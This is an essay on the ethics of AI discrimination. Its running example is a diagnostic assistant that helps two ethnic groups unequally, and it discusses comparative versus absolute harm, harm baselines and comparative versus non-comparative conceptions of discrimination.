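# Comparative and absolute harm in AI discrimination: systems that help a group but help it less than others

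## What counts as discrimination when everyone gains

Discrimination, in everyday speech and in moral philosophy, usually means treating some people worse than others because of a group they belong to. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something similar while helping every group, if it helps one group less than the others. Such cases separate comparative disadvantage from absolute harm, which tend to occur together. People suffer comparative disadvantage when they are treated worse than others or end up worse off than others. They suffer absolute harm when they end up worse off than they would have been in some stated alternative, whatever happens to anyone else. A worker who loses her job because she is a woman normally suffers both, so there is no need to decide which of the two made the firing discriminatory.

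Suppose a hospital starts to use an AI diagnostic assistant. Previously, its doctors correctly diagnosed 60% of patients in each of two ethnic groups, A and B. With the assistant, they correctly diagnose 90% of patients in group A and 75% in group B. Both groups have gained, but group B's risk of a wrong diagnosis, which used to equal group A's, is now two and a half times as high (25% compared with 10%). Has group B suffered discrimination, even though the assistant has cut its misdiagnoses by more than a third?

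Whether an AI assistant discriminates when it helps every group but helps some less than others depends partly on facts about the assistant and partly on what "discrimination" means. Philosophers disagree about the meaning more than one might expect.

### Disadvantage, because of, a trait

The simplest definition is the generic one in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Discrimination*. An act, rule or practice discriminates against someone if and only if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. Each part of this definition is disputed.

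If discrimination requires disadvantage, it must be clear what kind. An employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women still seems to discriminate against her, even if the firing leaves her better off overall because she then finds a better-paid job. A common reply is that discrimination requires only local disadvantage, a setback in one respect, and not global disadvantage, a setback to someone's life overall. This explains why the firing counts as discrimination, since the woman did lose her job. But it doesn't explain how the assistant could discriminate against group B, because it affects these patients in their diagnosis, and there they have gained.

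Group B is better off than it was before the hospital had the assistant, so if it is at a disadvantage, it must be by some other comparison. In an interview for the podcast Elucidations, the philosopher Nethanel Lipshitz says one can measure what an act does for a person on an absolute scale or against what some relevant comparison group has. A variant of the second method asks how the same person would have fared with a different trait. This helps with a workplace that employs only women, where firing a woman for being a woman still seems discriminatory even though there are no men to compare her with. Group B is behind on both versions of the second method. Its patients get less accurate diagnoses than group A's, and if membership of B is what lowers the accuracy, each of them would have had better odds of a correct diagnosis as a member of A. Which of these baselines should count is a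 separate problem.

"Because of" is also ambiguous. On a motivational reading, the trait must be among the reasons for which somebody acted, as when an employer counts it against an employee that she is a woman. On an explanatory reading, the trait need only causally explain the disadvantage, even if nobody thought about it. The usual test is to change the trait, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the disadvantage disappears. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, has argued that the choice of what to hold fixed can beg the question. In the hospital example, changing a patient's ethnicity but keeping her symptoms the same would exclude any difference that comes from how a disease shows itself in group B.

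On the most permissive view, discrimination can be based on any trait, even a star sign. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen requires membership of a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with each other across many parts of life. Race, sex and religion meet this requirement, unlike eye colour. A narrower view counts only groups that are already badly off, so the assistant could not discriminate against the members of group B if they were the privileged group in their society.

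### Whether wrongness belongs in the definition

The generic definition of discrimination does not imply that it is wrong. Andrew Altman, who wrote the previous Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination, distinguishes a moralised concept from a non-moralised one. On the moralised definition, discrimination consists of acts, practices or policies that wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage on people because of their membership in a salient social group, and the wrongness must rest at least partly on that link to the group. A manager who breaks a promise to an employee wrongs her, but that alone does not make it discrimination. The non-moralised definition drops the word "wrongfully". "Discrimination is wrong" is therefore true by definition in the moralised sense, but in the non-moralised sense it is a moral claim that may be false in particular cases.

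Lippert-Rasmussen takes an intermediate position in *Born Free and Equal?*. He rejects defining discrimination as objectionable disadvantageous treatment, and gives the example of an admissions officer with a private fondness for people from Omaha who did well in sports at high school. If the officer admits one of them ahead of another applicant, that is unjust, but Lippert-Rasmussen does not think it is discrimination. (Altman's moralised definition avoids this objection because it also requires a salient group.) The intermediate definition adds to the generic one that the act must belong to a widespread pattern of similar acts, and that its place in the pattern must make it harmful or disrespectful. An act that meets this definition can still be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a description of meeting it as "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".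 For the hospital, this means that the assistant's own figures could never be enough to establish discrimination. One would also have to know whether other medical tools, and other services, serve group B less well.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) treats what discrimination is and what makes it wrong as separate questions, and thinks that combining them causes confusion. A philosopher who narrows the definition to exclude every case that seems acceptable is making moral judgements, which go unexamined because they look like points about the meaning of a word.

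The legal scholar Deborah Hellman is not sure that anyone can separate the question of what discrimination is from the question of why it is wrong. In her review of *Born Free and Equal?*, Hellman (2014) finds it hard to see why a definition should require socially salient groups unless it already relies on some theory of the wrong. She suggests that one might start with paradigm cases such as racial segregation, work out what was wrong with them, and use the result to decide which doubtful cases count. The diagnostic assistant is a doubtful case, so on her approach one would decide whether it discriminates only after working out what made the paradigm cases wrong.

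How people use the word also matters. Ferracioli, in another review of *Born Free and Equal?*, points out that it would sound strange for an able-bodied passenger to complain of discrimination because a bus keeps a seat for disabled people, although a morally neutral definition would count the reserved seat as discrimination. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongful discrimination*, tested this kind of intuition. In one experiment, with 1,256 English speakers, some participants read that a policy or a piece of behaviour was discriminatory but not morally wrong, and rated how contradictory that was from 1 to 9. The average was 6.0, compared with about 2.5 when "selective" replaced "discriminatory" and 7.2 for words like "racist" and "sexist". The researchers also traced the word's history. American writers of the early nineteenth century could praise a man's "nice discrimination".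 The phrase "unjust discrimination" became common from the 1860s and then faded from the 1930s, presumably because the noun no longer needed the adjective.

Willemsen and colleagues conclude that the descriptive use no longer exists. That seems too strong, because the average answer was one point above the middle of the scale and answers varied widely. In an earlier experiment, the sentence about behaviour scored 5.05, practically the middle. But the results suggest that hospital staff will hear an accusation in the word "discriminatory" even when the speaker meant only a description.

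### The donor and the orphans

Suppose a donor gives money to orphaned children but, out of racism, gives less to children of one race than to the others. He has discriminated against those children, even though they are better off than if he had given nothing.

Altman gives a real example with the same structure. In the early twentieth century, Harvard University set a quota on the number of its Jewish students. Jewish applicants still received something of value, the chance to compete for a place, but the quota discriminated against all of them because it put them at a disadvantage relative to Christian applicants.

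These examples make a good case that discrimination does not require absolute harm, but they don't establish everything in the moralised definition. That definition combines two separable claims, that the disadvantage is relative to how others fare and that discrimination is wrong by definition. Thomsen (2015), in *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, accepts only the first. He defines direct discrimination by three conditions. An agent treats people who have some property differently from how she treats, or would treat, people who lack it; the difference is to their disadvantage; and she treats them differently because they have the property. The first condition already makes the definition comparative, and Thomsen describes the definition as purely descriptive, so some discrimination may be permissible. Hellman finds the same combination in Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition is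 "essentially comparative" and deliberately not moralised. Conversely, one could define discrimination as wrongfully denying people, because of their group, something they have a right to, without mentioning what others get.

The hospital cannot answer the charge of discrimination by pointing out that group B gained, any more than the donor could. Under the moralised definition, its critics must show three things: that group B is at a relative disadvantage, that this is on account of group membership, and that imposing the disadvantage was wrong, partly because it was on account of group membership. The figures establish the first but do not by themselves establish the second. Critics who call the assistant discriminatory because of the 15-point difference, and then infer that it must be wrong because discrimination is wrong, are arguing in a circle, since they must show wrongness before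 they can call it discrimination.

The orphan example can mislead because the donor's racism largely explains why his conduct seems wrong. Suppose instead that he gives less to the children of one race because a public fund, open only to them, already pays for half of what they need. He still gives them less because of their race, so if one looks only at his own gifts, he discriminates against them in the non-moralised sense. But few people would say that he wrongs them, even if the sums were the same as in the original example. Critics of the assistant therefore need to identify something that makes its conduct wrong, as racism does the donor's, and there are several rival theories of what that might be.

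### Direct and indirect discrimination

How the difference in accuracy arose also matters. Discrimination is direct when someone imposes a disadvantage on people because of their group membership. In 2002, for example, a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men, and the employee pointed to a sign announcing that policy. A tribunal found direct discrimination. Discrimination is indirect when a rule or system puts a group at a disadvantage without referring to it. The standard case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A company in North Carolina used a written test to decide promotions, and almost all of its black employees failed to qualify. The state had long given black children a far worse education, and the test did not measure skills that the jobs required. The Court ruled against the company although nobody had accused it of a racist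 motive.

Thomsen illustrates the difference with three hypothetical factory owners. One fires all the women because they are women. Another installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 cm tall can work at and fires everyone shorter, which includes every woman. A third draws lots to decide whom to fire, and by chance all the women lose. Thomsen thinks the lottery is not direct discrimination against women, because sex played no part in how the owner treated anyone.

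Any of these histories could explain the assistant's figures. If the developer gave group B a cheaper and weaker model because of its members' ethnicity, the discrimination would be direct. If group B's patients happened to come in on days when the software was malfunctioning, the case would resemble the lottery. More likely, the assistant learned from medical records that included very few patients from group B. That could happen without anyone thinking about ethnicity, and it would resemble *Griggs*, where a neutral procedure turned an old disadvantage into a new one. On the prevailing view among philosophers, this is indirect discrimination only if past direct discrimination explains why the records include so few of group B's patients. Eidelson would not call it discrimination even then, because he regards "indirect discrimination" as legal jargon for a different kind of problem.

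The developer might instead have known about the thin records and not cared. Altman, following Lippert-Rasmussen, treats a disadvantage caused by indifference to a group's interests as direct discrimination, even if no one intended it. On this view, two developers could sell identical software with identical results, and only the indifferent one would have discriminated directly.

Software can also blur the line between direct and indirect discrimination by using proxies. A model that never receives a patient's ethnicity may still rely on something that tracks it, such as a postcode. If the match were perfect, the model would sort patients exactly as if it had their ethnicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a proposal by Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen to put such perfect proxies in a separate category called "non-direct" discrimination.

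The hardest case to classify is one in which the illness leaves fainter signs in group B, and no developer could have done better than 75% with any amount of data. Membership of B then explains the lower accuracy, which is enough to satisfy the explanatory reading of "because of". But philosophers have not settled whether a group suffers indirect discrimination by doing worse than another group or by doing worse than it would under some alternative policy. In this case, group B does much worse than group A, but no worse than it would with any other assistant that anyone could build.

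## Worse off than what: the possible baselines

Group B's patients get better diagnoses than they used to, but worse ones than group A's patients. Whether the assistant has harmed them depends on the baseline, the alternative we measure harm against. There are at least six possible baselines. Suppose that without the assistant, the hospital's doctors would have kept diagnosing 60% of patients correctly, that the developer could have built an unbiased assistant for the same money with 85% accuracy in both groups, and that the medical authorities regard 80% as the minimum for a competent service.

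| Baseline | Accuracy at the baseline | Group B, at 75%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Group B before the assistant | 60% | 15 points better off |
| Group B if the hospital had not adopted the assistant | 60% | 15 points better off |
| Group B with an unbiased assistant | 85% | 10 points worse off |
| The same patients as members of group A | 90%, if membership explains the whole gap | 15 points worse off |
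| Group A's patients as they in fact are | 90% | 15 points worse off |
| A fixed standard | 80% | 5 points short |

The first two rows match only because of the assumption about the doctors. Suppose the hospital had planned a training course that would have raised their accuracy to 80% in both groups, and cancelled it to pay for the assistant. Group B would still be 15 points better off than before, but 5 points worse off than if the hospital had never bought the assistant. Most definitions of harm use the second comparison, with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition. On this account, an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

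The fourth row also compares the same patient across two worlds, but it measures comparative disadvantage rather than absolute harm, because nothing the hospital could have done would have made her a member of group A. How the hospital treats actual members of group A is still useful evidence of how it would have treated her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but it can be misleading. If most of group B lives near a branch of the hospital with old scanners, a patient there might have got the same poor diagnosis even if she had belonged to group A. She is then worse off than the average patient in group A, but no worse off than she would have been as a member of that group.

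The last row is a rough version of a non-comparative account of harm. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that causing people pain, disease, disability or death, among other things, harms them, however they would have fared otherwise. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, even though having the other half is not a bad state to be in. The account has a different problem with group B, which was 20 points short of the standard before the assistant was introduced and is now 5 points short. The remaining gap means that group B's diagnoses are still not good enough, but it doesn't show that the assistant is to blame.

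### What would have happened, and what should have

Even in very simple cases, it can be unclear what would have happened without the discrimination. In *The Injustice of Discrimination*, Knight imagines two people on a desert island with nothing to eat but coconuts. One has two coconuts and gives one to the other, but only because they belong to the same group. He would have given an outsider nothing. Knight sees no injustice here, because the favouritism helps somebody and harms nobody. In a variant with a third person, an outsider, the owner could split his spare coconut between the other two, but he gives all of it to the member of his own group.

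The outsider can complain on either measure. In absolute terms, she has half a coconut less than she would have had from an even split. In comparative terms, she has a whole coconut less than the recipient, where an even split would have left them equal. (Knight puts the comparative difference at half a coconut too, which seems to be a slip.)

Her absolute complaint assumes that the owner would otherwise have split the coconut. But he might have kept it, if group loyalty was his only reason for giving anything away. She would have had nothing either way, so only her comparative complaint would remain. Similarly, a developer might have built a diagnostic assistant only because group A's patients were a profitable market, and without that partiality to group A, the assistant might not exist.

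One could instead compare what happened with what should have happened. Knight quotes Lippert-Rasmussen setting out both options. On the no-discrimination baseline, discrimination is bad when it makes people worse off than they would have been without it. On the just-outcome baseline, it is bad when it makes them worse off than in a just outcome, or in the morally best one.

Knight prefers the just-outcome baseline because of how it treats affirmative action. In his example, each member of one group has ten units of resources, each member of another has one, and nothing justifies the difference. An employer then gives some jobs to members of the poorer group ahead of better-qualified members of the richer one. This policy makes the richer group worse off than it would have been without it, but not worse off than it would be in a just outcome.

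The two baselines can give different answers for group B. If group B has had worse health care than group A for generations, justice might require the developer to work on group B's illnesses first and reach, say, 88% there. Group B has then lost 13 points, rather than the 10 it has lost compared with an unbiased assistant. If medicine has instead neglected group A, justice might allow an assistant that favours group A, and group B might have lost nothing it was due. The just-outcome baseline is therefore unclear wherever the theory of justice behind it is unclear.

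### When removing the act changes nothing

Counterfactual baselines give odd results when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose the hospital would otherwise have bought a competitor's assistant with the same 15-point gap. Then buying this one made no difference to group B, even if an unbiased product was also on the market. In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Bengtson describes a racist who shoots a black person who would otherwise have died moments later under a truck. The racism seems to make the killing worse, or wrong in a further way, but it is hard to say that the victim would have been better off without it.

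Sometimes the victim of discrimination even gains from it. *Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr 2015) discusses a case of Lippert-Rasmussen's in which the head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish employee over a promotion. The employee has to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off than if he had stayed.

One repair is to remove more than the single act. Slavny and Parr describe two such baselines that Lippert-Rasmussen considers. The first removes the act and all later discrimination by anyone, so the employee might have had both a promotion and a safe life in Germany. In the second, everyone behaves permissibly from that moment on. Either would also handle the case of the competitor's assistant, provided that buying it would have been discriminatory. But neither changes what happened before the act. If group B's medical records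 are thin because earlier doctors turned its members away, they stay thin under both baselines, and an assistant trained on them may do no better than 75%.

Katharina Berndt Rasmussen (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, tries to improve the view that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. She compares how the victim fares with how the same person would have fared in the relevant alternative. The difficulty is that some discrimination seems wrong even though it does not reduce the victim's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she responds by counting being the object of a bad motive or a negative attitude as a harm in itself, though not a harm to welfare. The entry questions whether this kind of harm exists, and without independent support the proposal looks ad hoc. It is also of little use for most software, because it would cover a developer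 who despised group B but not one who simply trained a model on whatever records were available.

### Gains that hide losses

So far, "better off" has meant a single number. But the distinction between local and global disadvantage applies within medicine too. The assistant might raise overall diagnostic accuracy for group B from 60% to 75% but lower it for skin cancer from 70% to 50%, because it learned from pictures of lighter skin. Group B would then be worse off in one respect, even compared with its own situation before the assistant.

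Conversely, the hospital might spend more on follow-up care for group B, so that group B's patients end up as healthy as group A's despite their worse diagnoses. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that a disadvantage in one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. On this view, the 15-point gap alone could not establish an injustice.

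Discrimination involves some disadvantage by definition. If any local disadvantage were enough to make it wrong, every instance would be wrong by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. One way to avoid this is to count only certain local harms, such as humiliation, and not the disadvantage that made the act discriminatory.

Lippert-Rasmussen also complains that talk of indirect discrimination concerns group averages and ignores how harms and benefits are distributed within a group. A gain for the group can hide losses to some of its members. Suppose doctors used to diagnose 60 out of every 100 patients in group B correctly, and with the assistant they diagnose 75 correctly. They could be getting 15 more patients right and making no new mistakes. Or they could be getting right all 40 patients they would have misdiagnosed on their own, while misdiagnosing 25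 they would have got right. In the second case, those 25 patients are worse off than they would have been without the assistant, even though the group as a whole has gained.

### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues define harm for AI systems in a way that separates these possibilities. They introduce the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so an algorithm that compares only survival rates would rate them equally. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

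The definition needs a default action, which serves as the baseline. Let *a* be the action that the system took, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome, *ā* the default action, and *U* the person's utility, meaning how good things are for her. For a finite number of possible outcomes, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default action might have led to, and *P* is the probability that it would have led to *y′*, given what actually happened. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so cases where the person would have done worse under the default cannot cancel out her losses. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

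If a correct diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient gets a wrong diagnosis but would have got a correct one under the default. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. With "no assistant" as the default, the difference for group B is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, but the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.25. To narrow this range, the hospital would have to estimate how its doctors, working without the assistant, would have diagnosed the patients they misdiagnosed with it. With the unbiased assistant as the default, the difference is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10, so the harm is at least 0.10. This means that at least one in ten of group B's patients gets a wrong diagnosis that the unbiased assistant would have prevented.

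Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, but think that ordinary talk about harm usually implies a particular default. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, and the patient dies, the natural default is giving the treatment. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, so she has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed him.

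In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using standard practice as the default. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If prescribing that drug is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself and so counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default in such a case. That seems right, but the objection is still a useful warning about software. If a biased assistant becomes the standard of care and a hospital uses that standard as its default, the hospital will find that the assistant harms nobody, however badly it treats group B.

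Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if she ends up below the default utility and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The default can depend on what she was entitled to expect. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, sets the default at the customary 20%.

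They do not claim that their definition settles disputes. In one of their examples, a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than humans do misses a patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family argues that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only relevant comparisons are with what could have happened under that policy. Under the definition, the family and the hospital are disagreeing about the default.

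### The assistant that the developer could have built

Many people who seem to gain from discriminatory help are worse off than they would be if the help were unbiased. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen describes an aid agency that spends most, but not all, of its money on white, middle-aged, Protestant men. He uses the example to show that the disadvantage in discrimination is "interpersonal, not intrapersonal". The agency discriminates even though it leaves no one worse off than they were before, or than they would have been without it.

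But suppose the agency has a budget of £1 million for 1,000 people, and gives £1,500 to each of 500 favoured people and £500 to each of the other 500. An even split would have given everyone £1,000, so each person in the second group is £500 worse off than if the agency had spent the same money without favouritism. The donor who gives less to orphans of one race does them the same kind of absolute harm, if an unbiased donor would have shared out the same total.

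A developer can improve accuracy for one group without reducing it for another, but data and engineering time cost money. If the developer spent its whole data budget on group A's records when it could have spent half on group B's, group B is worse off than it would have been with another assistant the developer could have built.

Whether a better alternative existed also depends on whose options count. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who hires almost only men because few women are strong enough to operate the heavy machines the work requires. The employer has no choice, but the manufacturer could have designed the machines differently at no extra cost. Likewise, the hospital may have bought the best product on the market for group B, while the developer could easily have made a better one.

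In an example from Beckers and colleagues, the verdict depends on which options the model includes. A self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. With only those options in the model, the car harms Bob but does not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that third option to the model means the car strictly harmed him.

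"Unbiased" could also describe several alternatives. An assistant with 75% accuracy in both groups would have no accuracy gap, but it would leave group B as well off as it is now. So critics who say the assistant harms group B must specify an alternative and show that somebody could have provided it. The natural choice is the best the same developer could have done for both groups with the same resources.

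The developer could object that it merely failed to benefit group B. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have liked them, but she hasn't harmed him. She would have harmed him if she worked in a golf shop and he had already paid for the clubs. A hospital that group B's patients support through their taxes or insurance is more like the shop. A volunteer who releases a free diagnostic app is more like Alice the friend, and it is harder to say why he owed group B's members a better app. One possible reason is that he gave group A a better one, but then the claim of absolute harm would itself rest on a comparison.

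In some cases, nobody could have done better for group B. If the illness leaves fainter signs in group B, and no assistant could achieve more than 75% there, then the only way to close the gap is to make the assistant worse for group A. Group B is better off than it was before and than it would be without an assistant, and it is no worse off than it would be with any unbiased assistant that anyone could build. Its only possible complaint about the assistant is that group A does better.

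Such cases are probably rarer than developers would like to think, because a limit may only be temporary. Suppose few records of group B's patients exist, and collecting enough of them would take two years. No better assistant was possible at launch, but a developer that never started collecting records can't still claim that two years later.

### When helping A more makes B lose

Unequal help can also leave group B worse off than no help would. This happens with positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. The value of a strong job application, for example, depends on how it ranks against the others.

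Suppose that ten people apply for a job and the employer interviews the best four. Without AI, the applications from group A would score 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66, and those from group B 52, 56, 60, 64 and 68. The top four would be 68, 66, 64 and 62, so two people from each group would get interviews. Now suppose everyone uses an AI writing assistant that adds 10 points to each application from group A and 3 points to each from group B. The top four are now 76, 72 and 68 from group A, and 71 from group B. The applicant from group B who would have scored 64 now scores 67, but drops from third place to fifth and loses the interview. Every application has improved, but group B gets one interview instead of two. If the assistant had added 10 points to every application, or 3 to every application, the ranking would have stayed the same and each group would have kept its two interviews.

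The diagnostic assistant can have the same effect if treatment is scarce. Suppose 100 patients in each group need the same operation, and the hospital can perform only 120. Without the assistant, the doctors correctly diagnose 60 patients in each group, and all 120 have the operation. With it, they correctly diagnose 90 patients in group A and 75 in group B, a total of 165. If the hospital draws lots, group A can expect about 65 operations and group B about 55. Group B therefore gets 15 more correct diagnoses but about 5 fewer operations than it would without the assistant.

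## Whether the comparison itself makes the wrong, in philosophy and in law

If no assistant could diagnose more than 75% of group B correctly, group B's patients can complain only that group A's patients are diagnosed more accurately. Some philosophers and lawyers think this disparity can be a wrong in itself. Others think discrimination wrongs people by denying them something they were owed anyway, and that the better treatment of others only makes them notice.

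This dispute uses terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). Justice is comparative when what a person is due depends on what others can claim or receive, and non-comparative when facts about that person alone are enough to settle it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, the size of the slice of pie John should have normally depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and on the principle for dividing it. But if somebody has already promised John the whole pie, he is due all of it.

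Group B's complaint could be of either kind. The hospital may wrong these patients because it serves group A so much better. Or it may owe every patient a competent service, which the medical authorities put at 80% accuracy, and would wrong group B's patients even if group A did not exist. With accuracy at 90% for group A and 75% for group B, both complaints apply and are easy to confuse, but with some other figures only one would apply.

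| Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Who has a comparative complaint | Who has a non-comparative complaint, if 80% is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Group B | Group B |
| 75% | 75% | Nobody | Both groups |
| 90% | 82% | Group B | Nobody |
| 82% | 82% | Nobody | Nobody |

When both complaints apply, there may be two wrongs. Altman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a state that has a duty to educate all its citizens but educates only the white ones. The state wrongs its black citizens by treating them worse than white citizens. It also wrongs them by denying them an education, which would be wrong no matter how it treated anyone else.

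The two kinds of justice can also conflict. Suppose several students equally deserve an academic honour, but the university may award only a few. Honouring some of them is comparatively unjust to the others, but honouring none treats each of them worse than they deserve. A hospital that withheld the assistant from group A might face the same conflict, because it would remove the comparative injustice to group B but give group A's patients worse diagnoses than it could have.

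Some principles fit neither category. John Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. By analogy, if the hospital could choose between the present assistant and an unbiased one with 85% accuracy in both groups, group B would be due 85%. That figure isn't a fixed minimum, and it doesn't depend on what group A gets. It comes from comparing the available assistants. (Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for a hospital's purchases.)

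### Two concepts of discrimination

Hellman, in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), argues that American constitutional law draws on both comparative and non-comparative justice, and that judges confuse the two. On the comparative conception, a law discriminates when it fails to treat people as equals. On the non-comparative conception, it discriminates when it fails to treat each individual as she is entitled to be treated. According to Aziz Huq's review in the online law journal Jotwell, Hellman introduces the difference with the example of a professor who can grade students on a curve or grade each of them against a fixed standard, regardless of how the rest of the class performs.

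Hellman admits that a non-comparative conception of discrimination sounds odd, but one familiar view about race seems to have this form. On the "anticlassification" view, the government must not take a person's race into account when it decides how to treat her. Whether officials have broken this rule depends on how they reached their decision about her, not on how they treated anyone else. Hellman thinks the US Supreme Court's decisions against sex stereotypes rest on a similar right, each person's right to define his or her own gender identity.

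If patients have a right not to have their ethnicity considered, rather than a right to 80% accuracy, the diagnostic assistant's accuracy figures are irrelevant and only its use of ethnicity matters. If it does use ethnicity, group A's patients have the same complaint as group B's, even though they have gained twice as much. A developer who used patients' ethnicity to improve group B's diagnoses would face the same objection.

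Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, replied that there is only one concept of discrimination. Wrongful discrimination, by definition, means unjustified distinctions between people, so it must be comparative. When a white applicant complains that a university rejected him and admitted an equally qualified minority applicant, he is objecting that it considered race to his detriment, not that it considered race at all. Simons thinks that without the detriment he would have no complaint.

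Simons does accept that comparative and non-comparative injustice differ in general, and illustrates this with two offenders who played identical parts in a crime. The judge may impose anything from five to ten years, and gives one offender five and the other ten. Each sentence would be acceptable alone, so the second offender can complain only that the first got less. The judge could correct this by giving both the same sentence within that range. If the law instead entitles an offender to a five-year sentence and he gets seven, only reducing his sentence to five years would correct the injustice.

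The 15-point difference between groups A and B is like the unequal sentences. The hospital could remove it by raising group B to 90% (levelling up) or by lowering group A to 75% (levelling down), which would not help group B. Group B's shortfall from the 80% standard is like the seven-year sentence, and the hospital cannot fix it by changing anything for group A.

Hellman drew roughly this contrast between remedies, but Simons thinks she overstated it. A non-comparative right can leave room for choice: if any sentence from three to five years would be lawful and deserved, the judge can impose any of them without violating the offender's rights. And a comparative right sometimes requires one particular result. Simons also argues that the two kinds of right can work together. Suppose the judge sentences the first offender to three years and then decides that five would have been correct, but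 the law forbids increasing a sentence already imposed. Equality then requires three years for the second offender as well. By the same reasoning, if group A's patients are entitled to keep their current standard of care, the hospital can achieve equality only by improving group B's diagnoses.

The hardest case for Simons is his own hypothetical, in which the US tax authority requires black taxpayers to file by 1 April and white taxpayers by 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. Neither group is worse off over time, yet the policy is troubling. Simons concedes that it might violate a non-comparative right, but he offers another explanation. He argues that an agency that sorts people by race merely for administrative convenience shows indifference to American racial history and may aggravate racial divisions. He concludes that even here the unease comes from a concern with inequality.

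### The complaint, the ground and the value

In her answer, *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, Hellman distinguishes three things people might mean by calling a wrong comparative. The first is that the complaint takes a comparative form, such as "I got this when she got that." The second is that the ground of the wrong is comparative, so that one cannot tell whether someone received the right treatment without looking at how others were or would be treated. The third is that the underlying value is equality rather than, say, freedom. Hellman's thesis is only about the ground. She thinks Simons's arguments mostly concern the form of the complaint or the underlying value, and that neither settles what makes the treatment wrong.

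Her example is a sentencing guideline that fixes the penalty for an offence at five years. Whether an offender got the right sentence depends only on the guideline, even though the reason for having guidelines may be to make sentences more equal. Similarly, one might support a universal right to health care because it would reduce inequality, but someone who is denied care can show that her right has been violated without comparing herself to anyone else.

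A patient in group B, who has a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis, will probably complain that patients in group A have a 90% chance, because the higher figure shows that better diagnosis is possible. We can test whether the comparison itself makes the wrong by supposing that group A's chance is also 75% while hers stays the same. If she still has the same complaint, the comparison was only evidence of the wrong.

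Hellman is right that Simons cannot settle the dispute by definition, but her main example supports her less than she suggests. Simons points out in a footnote that race can affect a decision's outcome only if it gives some people an advantage or disadvantage relative to others. So a right that race should not affect one's treatment seems to contain a comparison. Hellman can reply that the comparison only helps to prove that race played a part, and that the wrong lies in race playing a part. In the tax example, if everyone had to follow the schedule that black taxpayers follow, black taxpayers would file on the same dates as before, and nobody would object. Whether this changes the treatment of black taxpayers, or only that of white taxpayers, depends on whether being sorted by race is itself a way of being treated.

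A right to 80% accuracy avoids this difficulty because it doesn't refer to anyone else. But violating it hardly seems like discrimination, since a hospital that gave everyone 75% accuracy would violate it just as much. Hellman grants that "discrimination" loses its "moral resonance" on the non-comparative conception. Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Altman quotes, holds that one can rebut an accusation of discrimination by showing that one would have treated anyone else at least as badly.

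The legal scholar Denise Réaume presses the opposite objection, which Altman also discusses. If discrimination were essentially comparative, she argues, levelling down should satisfy its victims as well as levelling up. But people who cannot vote ask for the vote, and would not be content if the state abolished voting. Altman replies that this only shows they know which solution would leave them better off. Abolishing the vote would wrong everyone, but it would not be discrimination. That seems right, and it means that a hospital could stop discriminating and still act badly. (Whether levelling down makes anything better in even one respect is a further dispute.)

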